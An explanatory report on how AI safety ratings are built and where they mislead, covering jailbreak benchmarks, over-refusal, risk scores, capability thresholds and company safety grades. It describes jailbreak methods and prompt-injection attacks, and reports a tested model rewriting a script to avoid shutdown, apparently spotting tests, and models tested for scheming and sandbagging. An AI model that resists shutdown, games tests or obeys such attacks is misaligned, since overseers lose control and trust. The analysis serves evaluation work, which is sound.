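A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's training to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for bomb-making instructions as a scene in a play. According to Stanford HAI, several leading models received ratings of Good or Very Good on AILuminate in ordinary use, but every model's safety performance fell when testers used jailbreaks.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft version of the test, gives results for 39 systems. Under attack, 29 fell by one grade, six fell by two, and four kept their grades. No system got better than a Good. MLCommons reports elsewhere that all 39 did worse under attack than in ordinary use, so the four that kept their grades probably did worse too, but not by enough to drop a grade.

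The bands are wide because the reference rate in this test is high. The cut-offs between grades are 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4%. A system that gives a forbidden answer to one prompt in five would receive a grade of Good on this scale, but Poor if the reference rate were 4%.

The same cut-offs give a rough idea of how much some systems' violation rates rose. Five systems went from Good to Poor, so their rates at least doubled, from under 23.1% to 46.3% or more. One went from Very Good to Fair, so its rate at least tripled. These results are good evidence that jailbreaks work, but MLCommons removed the systems' names, so buyers can't use the results to choose a model that resists jailbreaks.

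How far a score falls also depends on how hard the attacker tries. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study by PRISM Eval, a company that tests AI models, in which software repeatedly adjusted its jailbreaks to suit the target. The effectiveness of the prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others. A model could therefore do well against a fixed list of jailbreaks simply because they were developed on a different model.

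### The Aymara matrix

Aymara, an American startup that makes software for testing AI models, publishes its results as percentages, without comparing them to a reference model. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) describes how the company built its matrix of scores. Aymara started with ten written policies, one for each domain. The policy on malicious use, for example, forbids help with phishing, scams and fraud. Its software then turned each policy into 25 prompts designed to get a model to break it. Twenty commercial models answered all 250 prompts in May and June 2025, and an AI judge marked each response as safe or unsafe. Each cell of the matrix shows the percentage of responses marked safe.

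| | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Average for a model | 86.2% (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 52.4% (Command R) |
| Average for a domain | 95.7% (misinformation) | 24.3% (privacy and impersonation) |
| Single cell | 100% | 8.7% |

Scores vary more between domains than between models, and some of that variation probably comes from the policies and prompts. Contreras's examples of misinformation prompts include a question about whether vaccines really cause autism, which a model can pass by answering correctly. The privacy policy forbids any content falsely attributed to a real person. Contreras suggests that developers may regard impersonations of public figures as creative or satirical, and so may restrict them less. The same low privacy mark could therefore result from revealing people's home addresses or from writing a joke speech attributed to a politician.

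To check the judge, Contreras first used a second AI system to find prompts on which the judge had applied a policy inconsistently. Contreras dropped the 24 it found, leaving 226 prompts and 4,520 responses. Then one person marked a sample of 226 responses, 5% of the total, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge and the person agreed on 93% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge flagged 91% of the responses that the person considered unsafe, and the person agreed with 89% of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts.

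That is strong agreement, but it comes from a single rater and covers only the prompts left after the most ambiguous ones were removed. The check also covers only the AI model's verdicts on the answers, although the same model wrote the prompts. If the model has no information about a certain kind of scam, it won't write prompts about that scam or recognise it in a response. A person who reviews only the verdicts can't tell that those prompts are missing.

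Each cell's score is based on only 20 to 25 responses, so one response changes it by four or five percentage points. Claude Haiku 3.5's score of 45.5% for privacy and impersonation represents 10 safe responses out of 22. If those 22 prompts were a random sample of all the prompts Aymara might have used, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 65%.

Contreras tested whether the differences between models could be due to chance. The models as a group differed significantly, but no individual pair did after a correction for the number of comparisons. The matrix can still distinguish the best model from the worst. The analysis did not detect this difference because it used ten domain averages for each model, and so treated the large differences between domains as noise. If we compare Claude Haiku 3.5 and Command R on the individual prompts instead, the gap of 34 points is about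 eight times its standard error, far too large to be due to chance.

At the top of the table, Claude Haiku 3.5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.2 points, which is less than one response in 226. The first five models are within a single point of each other, and a new set of prompts could easily change their order.

### Models that refuse too much

A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would do extremely well in both tests. It would score 100% in the Aymara matrix, since Contreras counts refusals as safe. Its true violation rate on AILuminate would be zero, so only mistakes by the judge could keep it from being rated Excellent.

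Both publishers reasonably accept refusals, because refusing is usually the right response to a request for help with a crime. But a test made up only of such requests can't distinguish a model with good judgement from one that refuses any prompt containing a word like "bomb" or "overdose". A hospital that bought the second model because of its grade might find that it won't answer a nurse's questions about overdoses.

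To measure over-refusal, an evaluator has to include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and count refusals of those as failures. HELM Safety, a suite of five tests from Stanford, includes XSTest, which examines the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The suite's headline figure is the mean of the five scores, so a weakness in one test can be hard to see. A model with 0.75 on XSTest and perfect scores on the other four would average 0.95. According to Stanford HAI, most of the models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98, and the suite may no longer be fine-grained enough to distinguish the leading ones.

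### RiskRubric's pillars and weights

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes security in cloud computing and AI, launched RiskRubric in September 2025. RiskRubric covers more than responses to harmful prompts. At launch, the alliance gave each model over 1,000 prompts to test its reliability and over 200 adversarial ones, and reviewed the developer's documentation.

The results become indicators. Examples in *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) include whether a crafted prompt can make a model reveal its hidden instructions and whether the model discloses personal information. The indicators feed into six "pillars", which together produce a score from 0 to 100 and a letter grade from A to F.

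In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) announced new weights for a second version, which the Alliance planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. SecurityBrief US reports that Tumeryk, one of the companies that will run the tests, has released a beta version of its score for the new framework.

| Pillar | Original weight | Change | Weight in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | down 5 points | 20% |
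| Privacy | 20% | down 4 points | 16% |
| Reliability | 20% | down 4 points | 16% |
| Safety | 15% | up 1 point | 16% |
| Transparency | 15% | up 1 point | 16% |
| Excessive Agency | none | new pillar | 16% |
| Reputation | 5% | dropped | none |

Catteddu explains that Reputation mixed up a vendor's track record with its model's behaviour. Its replacement, Excessive Agency, covers whether a system stays within its assigned scope. This matters more now that the Alliance intends to rate AI agents as well as models. It will also rate MCP servers, programs that connect models to outside tools and data. Version 2 adjusts the scoring for each type of system and adds a confidence index that depends on how many evaluators contributed to a score.

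New weights can change a score even if the model stays the same. If the overall score is a simple weighted average, a model with 40 for Security and 90 for everything else would rise from 77.5 to 80 under the new weights, while a model with 80 on all the original pillars and 30 for Excessive Agency would fall from 80 to 72. The new weights reflect a judgement about what matters. They may well be better, since a buyer of an AI agent should care whether it exceeds its instructions, but a buyer mainly worried about data theft would learn more from the Privacy and Security scores than from the letter grade.

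The letter also combines different kinds of evidence. Version 2 gives Transparency as much weight as Safety, so a developer could presumably raise its score by publishing better documentation, without changing how its model behaves.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) calculates risk from impact, likelihood and attack success rate, then weights the results and normalises them (converts them to a common scale). For example, a count of leaked records and a success rate must both be converted to points before they can be added.

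This conversion can matter as much as the official weights. Suppose it gives nearly all models a score between 85 and 90 for Privacy but anywhere from 20 to 95 for Reliability. Reliability would then influence the ranking far more, even though both pillars have a weight of 16%, because it could separate two models by 12 points in the overall score and Privacy would usually separate them by less than one.

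### When attack success rate stands in for likelihood

RiskRubric treats likelihood and attack success rate as separate inputs, while Snyk, a company that sells security software, bases likelihood on the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that succeed. Snyk's *AI Model Risk Intelligence* (2026) describes a score from 0 to 1,000, calculated by multiplying likelihood by impact, on which lower is better. Impact is the damage the attacker's goal would do, given how the customer plans to use the model.

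Snyk's method has several strengths. Its attacks include conversations that escalate over many turns, which AILuminate's safety test leaves out. Snyk also tests each model with a basic defence, standing instructions to resist manipulation, so the results are closer to what an attacker would face in practice. Snyk breaks down the score by the attacker's goal, such as extracting personal data, and separates direct attacks from indirect ones, in which the attacker puts instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent will read.

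But attack success rate is a conditional probability. It is the chance that an attack succeeds, given that someone tries it. The likelihood of harm also depends on who attacks, how often they do so, and what they can do with the output. For one type of attack, the relationship is roughly this:

Harms per year = attempts per year × attack success rate × share of successes that lead to harm

Here are two systems with invented numbers:

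| | Internal office tool | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 100,000 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 2% |
| Successful attacks per year | 4 | 2,000 |
| Share of successes that lead to harm | 1% | 1% |
| Expected harms per year | 0.04 | 20 |

The chatbot causes 500 times as many harms as the office tool. Yet if the impact of each attack is the same, a score that uses attack success rate as likelihood rates the office tool as 20 times as risky. Snyk adjusts the impact to suit the planned use, which helps with severity, but an estimate of the damage from one successful attack doesn't include the number of attempts.

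Snyk says that multiplying the two factors discounts a "rare-but-catastrophic" attack. "Rare" is misleading here, because a low attack success rate means that an attack seldom works in tests, not that people seldom try it. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The discount could therefore badly understate the risk of a catastrophic attack, which needs to work only once.

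An average over many types of attack has a similar problem. If nine jailbreaks never work on a model and a tenth always does, the average attack success rate is 10%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth will succeed every time.

The success rate also omits the last part of the formula, what the output enables. A judge can confirm that a response contains instructions for making a nerve agent without knowing whether they would work. A weak model that gives a confident but useless recipe gets the same mark as a strong model that gives a correct one. The strong model could have a much lower attack success rate and still be far more dangerous. AILuminate's standard partly addresses this by generally allowing information that is common knowledge and too general to act on, since an attacker gains little from information any search engine would find. An uplift study would measure more directly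 what the output enables.

Older methods in computer security require some of the missing information. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, also multiplies likelihood by impact, but testers using its method start by gathering information about the attacker. A set of test prompts can't provide that information for an AI model, but usage logs or incident reports might.

Attack success rate is most useful for comparing models that would do the same job. If a bank is choosing between two models for its customer chatbot, either one would have much the same customers and attackers, and so face a similar, though unknown, number of attacks. The model with half the attack success rate should therefore suffer about half as many successful attacks. This assumes that the test attacks resemble the real ones and that attackers don't target whichever model has the best-known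 jailbreak. The comparison fails when the jobs differ, because a coding agent and a customer chatbot could both score 300 out of 1,000 while facing very different numbers of attacks.

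## How do capability test results become a risk level?

A model that readily gives forbidden answers may do little harm if the answers are useless. Capability tests measure whether the model's help is useful. To turn the results into a risk level such as "high", an evaluator has to summarise the hardest work the model can do and then decide what harm someone could cause with a model that capable. Some evaluators also consider safeguards when they set the level. Others set the level first and use it to decide which safeguards the model needs.

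### From success rates to a capability level

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a simple way to summarise a model's ability. The company, which tests the security of AI models, sorts its tasks into levels of difficulty, runs each task several times and plots the share of attempts that succeed at each level. The curve usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle range and ends near zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

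Suppose a model gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 80% | 30% | 8% | 0% |

The curve falls from 30% at level 3 to 8% at level 4, so it crosses the 10% cut-off between them. A straight line between those points reaches 10% after 20 percentage points of the 22-point fall. Since 20/22 is about 0.9, the capability level is 3.9. With a 50% cut-off, the level is 2.6, because the line falls from 80% at level 2 to 30% at level 3 and reaches 50% after 30 points of that 50-point fall.

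The right cut-off for a model's success rate depends on how much a failed attempt hurts the attacker. If an attacker can quietly try one exploit after another, only one has to work, which is a reason to choose a low cut-off. But an attacker who wants a model to run a whole operation unattended needs it to succeed most of the time.

The curve doesn't show whether repeated attempts would help, as they can with jailbreaks. A model with an 8% chance of solving each level 4 task would have the same capability level as one that always solves the same 8% of the tasks and never solves the rest. An attacker who keeps trying will probably solve any given task with the first model, but extra attempts with the second achieve nothing.

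The decimal places are also not very reliable. If the 8% represents 2 successes in 25 attempts, one more success would raise it to 12% and the capability level to 4.2. Because the levels are ordinal, the step from 3 to 4 may also be much larger than the step from 2 to 3. Irregular accepts that a single number loses information but argues that decision-makers often need one.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts cyber tasks into four categories by the human experience they require, from novice to expert. In 2023 models could manage apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. In 2025 they started completing expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years. These labels are easier to understand than "level 4", but "started completing" is in effect a very low cut-off, and a model that meets it may still fail most expert tasks.

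### What a capability level leaves out

An evaluator needs a *threat model* to get from a capability level to a risk. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, what steps they would take, and what each step requires. An attacker can usually reach a goal by several routes. Irregular treats each route as a set of minimum capabilities and considers a model to pose the risk if it meets every minimum for at least one route.

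The company's example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks with no human help. A model is irrelevant to this threat if it can only write spear-phishing emails, which trick a particular person into opening a file or giving up a password. If it also has a basic ability to exploit security flaws and move from one computer to the next, the risk rises sharply.

Here is how that might look with two routes and two models, again with invented numbers:

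| | Phishing | Exploiting flaws | Moving through a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 requires | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Route 2 requires | nothing | 4 | 3 |
| Model A | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Model A's three capabilities average 2.7 and Model B's average 2.5, but Model B can complete the first route and Model A can't complete either. An evaluator that used the averages would therefore wrongly rank Model A as the higher risk for this threat.

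The required levels depend on judgement about how real attacks work. Two evaluators could agree on every test score and still disagree about the risk if only one of them thinks route 1 requires level 3 in exploiting flaws. Irregular also advises fitting threat models to each organisation's concerns, so a bank and a hospital could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same scores.

Developers do similar work when they choose thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes how they map pathways from a model to severe outcomes, starting with broad types of catastrophe and narrowing these to specific outcomes that a model might help an adversary cause.

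Minimum requirements give a yes-or-no result, which can exaggerate small differences. If Model B scored 1.9 for moving through a network, it would fail route 1 and appear to add no risk. A probabilistic model avoids this. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson et al., 2026) examines the use of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones leading to it. Cyber evaluation results can inform these probabilities.

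Suppose an intruder has a 40% chance of getting into a company's network, then a 25% chance of reaching its main servers, and then a 50% chance of shutting them down before anyone reacts. The chance of completing all three steps is 5%. If an AI model raises the chance of the second step to 50%, the overall chance doubles to 10%. Tests of the model could help estimate the second probability, but they would be little help with the third, which depends partly on how quickly the company's staff respond.

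### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI combines capability and safeguards in one number. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in 2025 with models from 15 developers, covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each domain, a model gets a capability score and a safety score. The capability tests include capture-the-flag tasks and problems about laboratory protocols. The safety tests measure, for example, how often the model refuses dangerous biology questions and how well it resists jailbreaks. For loss of control, the safety tests include one for honesty, because a dishonest model might misrepresent what it can do.

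The Risk Index combines the capability and safety scores, so a model can have a high index because it is very capable, because its safeguards are weak, or both. How an evaluator combines the scores affects the ranking. To illustrate this, the table below applies two formulas to four invented models. The first formula multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety (100 minus the safety score) and divides by 100. The second averages capability and the shortfall.

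| Model | Capability | Safety | Multiplied | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80 | 90 | 8 | 45 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| E | 40 | 35 | 26 | 52.5 |
| F | 45 | 60 | 18 | 42.5 |

Multiplication makes model C the least risky by a wide margin, because its strong safeguards offset most of its capability. Averaging makes it riskier than F. The choice of method depends on how much one trusts the safeguards. Multiplying makes sense if a safety score of 90 means that the model withholds nearly all dangerous help, but it greatly understates the risk from C if a determined attacker could get round the safeguards in an afternoon.

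Concordia also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", which needs no such formula. A model is on this frontier if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. In the table, C, D and E are on the frontier, but F is not, because D is more capable and less safe. The most capable model is always on the frontier, however good its safeguards, because no other model has a higher capability score. Being on the frontier is therefore not a warning in itself, and readers need to look at where on it a model sits. In 2025, most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They had much higher capability scores than other models but about the same safety scores.

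The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found record levels of the Risk Index in every domain. Over the previous year, the highest index that any model had reached rose by these amounts:

| Domain | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

These figures track the highest index recorded so far in each domain, which can't fall. They describe the riskiest models on the market, while the GPT and Claude families had low indices throughout. They also don't show that loss-of-control risk grew three times as fast as chemical risk, because percentage changes in an index depend on where its zero is. An index that goes from 40 to 52 rises by 30%, but if the evaluator had set the scale 20 points lower, the same change would be from 20 to 32, a rise of 60%.

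In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* announced that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in July and reported in August that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold. That rise is much larger than any in 2025. But a new version can bring new benchmarks or a new scale, so the August rise can't be added to the earlier ones unless the older models are rescored on the same basis. If the index jumps when a model crosses a threshold, a modest gain in ability could also explain much of the rise.

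Outside tests are especially useful for Chinese models, because their developers publish few results of their own. The Indian Express article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Only 31 had a published safety result that the reviewers could match to the specific model, and only nine had one by the day of release.

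DeepSeek, one of those nine companies, commissioned a much more detailed assessment of one of its models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the platform's four domains plus a fifth, harmful manipulation. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings. In all five domains, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and proprietary models. For example, it could help a user find and exploit flaws in software, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

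Developers infer that one model is less risky than another when it scores lower on capability tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes this as a "relative" assessment, in which a developer compares a new model with one it has already evaluated. For instance, a consistently lower score in biology suggests that the new model is less useful for making a biological weapon. The inference works only if the two models have similar safeguards and similar users. Concordia AI warns that a less capable model can still be riskier to deploy, and the safeguards on DeepSeek's model are easier to bypass.

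### The Shanghai laboratory's zones

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory places models in green, yellow and red zones instead of giving them an index score. It wrote the underlying framework with Concordia AI, but the zones and the Risk Index are separate ratings. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the framework to 18 models.

The laboratory analyses each risk by its *deployment environment*, *threat source* and *enabling capability*. In a network intrusion, for example, a criminal gang (the threat source) might use an agent with internet access and hacking tools (the deployment environment) that can turn a flaw into a working exploit (the enabling capability). The same skill in a chatbot with no tools would be a different and probably less worrying scenario.

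This analysis produces a red line, which marks an outcome the laboratory considers intolerable, and a yellow line, which marks a concrete scenario that could contribute to such an outcome. The yellow line serves as an early warning. Developers can release a green model as usual and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The developer of a red model should suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

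No model crossed a red line. The results by risk were:

| Risk | What the laboratory tested | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Capture-the-flag tasks, and getting from a flaw to a working exploit unaided | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Whether a model seems to pursue its assigned goal while secretly pursuing another | All green |
| Self-replication | Whether an agent can set up a working copy of itself on another machine | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
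| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, and deliberately doing badly in tests | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | How far a conversation shifts the opinions of people or other models | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical | Dangerous knowledge, refusals, and finding errors in biological protocols | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion | Fraud by groups of agents | None assigned |

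The 18 models included Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, along with several much smaller ones. The laboratory left out some stronger models already available, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3. The "mostly green" result therefore depends partly on which models it chose. The result also dates from July 2025, and models have become far more capable since then.

The names of the risks can also mislead. The rating for uncontrolled AI research is based on a test for hidden goals, which measures a model's propensity rather than its research ability. A model could be excellent at building better AI systems and still be rated green because it showed no sign of a hidden goal.

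For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory says it could not rule out that the models were in the yellow zone, and that firmer claims would require detailed threat modelling. This is weaker than finding that the models were in that zone. A one-colour label would hide the difference, although a cautious developer might respond the same way to both.

The laboratory has since issued an update, F1.5, which adds 17 more complex cyber scenarios. For uncontrolled AI research, the laboratory now examines how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools, so a model's 2025 zone for that risk and its zone under F1.5 would be based on quite different evidence.

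AI45Lab's project web page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists severity and likelihood scales among the framework's main features, to help teams set priorities consistently, but it doesn't give the bands. Such scales could distinguish risks that the zones treat alike. A yellow rating for persuasion and a yellow rating for biological weapons call for the same kind of response, even though the worst outcomes are very different. But a team that combines the two scales in a grid will face the problems that Cox identified.

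### What developers' thresholds measure

Many developers set thresholds for their own models to mark capabilities that would pose severe risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches *High* if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* if it could open up unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In cyber security, a model would be Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The Signal (2026), a newsletter, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI declared its forthcoming model, Astra, the first to meet that threshold and restricted its most dangerous abilities to a vetted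 group.

The framework therefore specifies how severe the harm must be but gives no probability for it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that a plausible causal pathway to severe harm is one of five criteria a category of risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it. The institute adds that the framework doesn't set out the specific methods behind these threat models, so outsiders can't easily check whether the pathways are right.

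Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, depend on who a model could help and with what kind of weapon. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known types of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes, and the people helped may be a team that includes experts. OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology similarly distinguish helping novices with known weapons from helping experts with new ones.

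In both schemes, the higher level changes both the user and the weapon. A model might greatly help experts make a known weapon but be too technical for novices. It could miss the lower threshold because it doesn't help novices enough, and the higher one because the weapon isn't new, even though a hostile government would find it very useful.

The wording also leaves a lot to judgement. "Significantly help" could mean raising a novice's chance of success from 1% to 5%, or from 1% to 50%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. A number would make it easier to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, provided someone could measure it. Evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a weapon and count how many succeed, so they would still have to infer the number from safer tasks.

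### Do safeguards count before or after the level?

The main ratings compare as follows:

| Rating | What the line or number measures | Treatment of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Capability level from success rates | The hardest tasks a model completes at a chosen rate | Not counted |
| Risk Index | Capability and safety scores combined | Counted in the number |
| Green, yellow and red zones | Closeness to a threat scenario or an intolerable outcome | Partly counted, because some tests include refusals |
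| High and Critical | Ability to amplify or create routes to severe harm | Considered after the level |
| CB-1 and CB-2 | Ability to help certain people make certain weapons | Considered after the level |

Developers generally set the risk level as if the model had no safeguards. Stelling and colleagues quote a framework whose critical capability levels are those that pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures". If safeguards counted, refusal training could lower a model's level, and a developer might then decide that the model didn't need strong safeguards because it already had some.

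According to The Signal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with two sets of safeguards, and only verified researchers in cyber security and the life sciences can use Mythos, the less restricted version. A threshold for the underlying capability should give both the same level, but an index that includes refusals would probably give Mythos a much higher risk score. The shared level shows what the model could do if misused, while the separate scores show how easily an ordinary user could get it to do so.

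The DeepSeek assessment gives some idea of how large the difference can be. Concordia AI found that the model rewrote a script to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant tests without guardrails and in 12% with them. Both figures need caution because the model often seemed to recognise such benchmarks as tests. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses cut its safety performance by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points.

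A company that uses DeepSeek's model through a service with guardrails can reasonably use the better figures. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without guardrails, so the developer and regulators also need to consider the worse ones. Anyone who publishes a rating with only one figure should at least state which version of the system it describes.

As models cross more of these thresholds, the case for releasing them depends increasingly on safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that developers' main plan for preventing misuse through their own services is to use classifiers, which are models that detect and block dangerous outputs. Their frameworks also cover the theft of a model's weights. A thief could run the stolen model without the classifiers, so the relevant rating for that threat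 is the one from before safeguards are applied.

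## What do safety grades for AI companies measure?

Safety grades for AI companies measure a developer's policies, disclosures and known conduct, with test results for its models as one input at most. For example, a company's security determines whether a thief could steal a model's weights, and testers can't examine that security by questioning the model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the grades don't certify how safely individual models perform.

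Two of the main ratings differ in scope. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades a company's whole safety record, while the research group SaferAI scores only a company's safety framework, the document in which the company explains how it will manage catastrophic risks.

### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth and latest edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains:

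| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Turning limits on risk into measurable thresholds |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy |
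| Information Sharing | 10 | Publishing the standing instructions given to models |

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base a Governance grade mostly on a company's legal structure and another mostly on how it treats whistleblowers.

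The institute converts the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

Only four of the 37 indicators are model benchmark scores, all in the Current Harms domain. If reviewers gave every indicator in that domain equal weight, the benchmarks would make up about 7% of the overall score. In the Risk Assessment domain, reviewers rate how thoroughly a company tests its models, not how well the models perform.

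### The grades in Summer 2026

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
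| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Companies scored lowest in Existential Safety. Reviewers found that even the top three had no explicit safety strategy, and graded them above an F only because of their research and support for outside researchers. In Risk Assessment, reviewers noted that no company had run an uplift study on its flagship model.

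The letter grades depend partly on rounding. The published grades fit a rule of rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade instead, Anthropic would get a B-, and Mistral would be the only company with an F. The institute graded OpenAI's 2.28 inconsistently, as a C in the report's scorecard and a C+ in the text of its results chapter.

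Rounding also makes some changes look larger than they are. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from December 2025, and lost a grade when its score fell by 0.03 points. Alibaba Cloud fell almost four times as far, from 0.98 to 0.87, and kept its D-. Between the two editions, the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Those additions could easily shift a score by a few hundredths even if the company did nothing differently.

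The institute states the main limits of its method. It relies mostly on public information, so it struggles to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights, so the index excludes that spending. The institute also says it probably understates current harms and may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document.

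### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI uses a detailed marking scheme instead of relying on reviewers' discretion. The scheme has 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards, for instance) and governing the whole process. Stelling and colleagues apply the scheme to the frameworks of twelve developers.

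Each criterion gets one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice, 50% means it covers the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a sheet of scores on SaferAI's criteria, shows how the scores add up. In decision-making, Anthropic scored 25% for naming the people responsible for each risk, 0% for a management risk committee, 75% for rules on whether to go ahead with a model and 75% for procedures after an incident. The four criteria have equal weight, so Anthropic's decision-making score was 44%. Decision-making makes up a quarter of the governance score, which makes up a quarter of the total. A company that went from no risk committee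 to a perfect one would gain only about 1.6 percentage points overall.

In the paper, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, comes third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. Advice from the people who wrote the marking scheme is an obvious advantage, though it doesn't make G42's score wrong.

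Stelling and colleagues also calculate what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. With the normal weights, that score is 54%, three times the median. Some of the best practices come from companies with low overall scores. Cohere has the lowest overall score but the highest score, 75%, for giving priority to the most severe and probable risks. Naver, second from last overall, gets 90% for specifying how often it will test its models.

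The 54% figure is good evidence against the claim that better frameworks are impossible, because some company has already written each of the commitments behind it. It's weaker evidence that one company could carry out all of them at once. The figure is also probably a little too high. If scorers sometimes give 50% to a passage that deserves 25%, taking the highest of twelve scores tends to select those mistakes.

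The other 46 points are for things that no company's framework fully covers. For example, no company promises in its framework not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

These scores apply to particular documents and can quickly become outdated. The paper assesses Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026.

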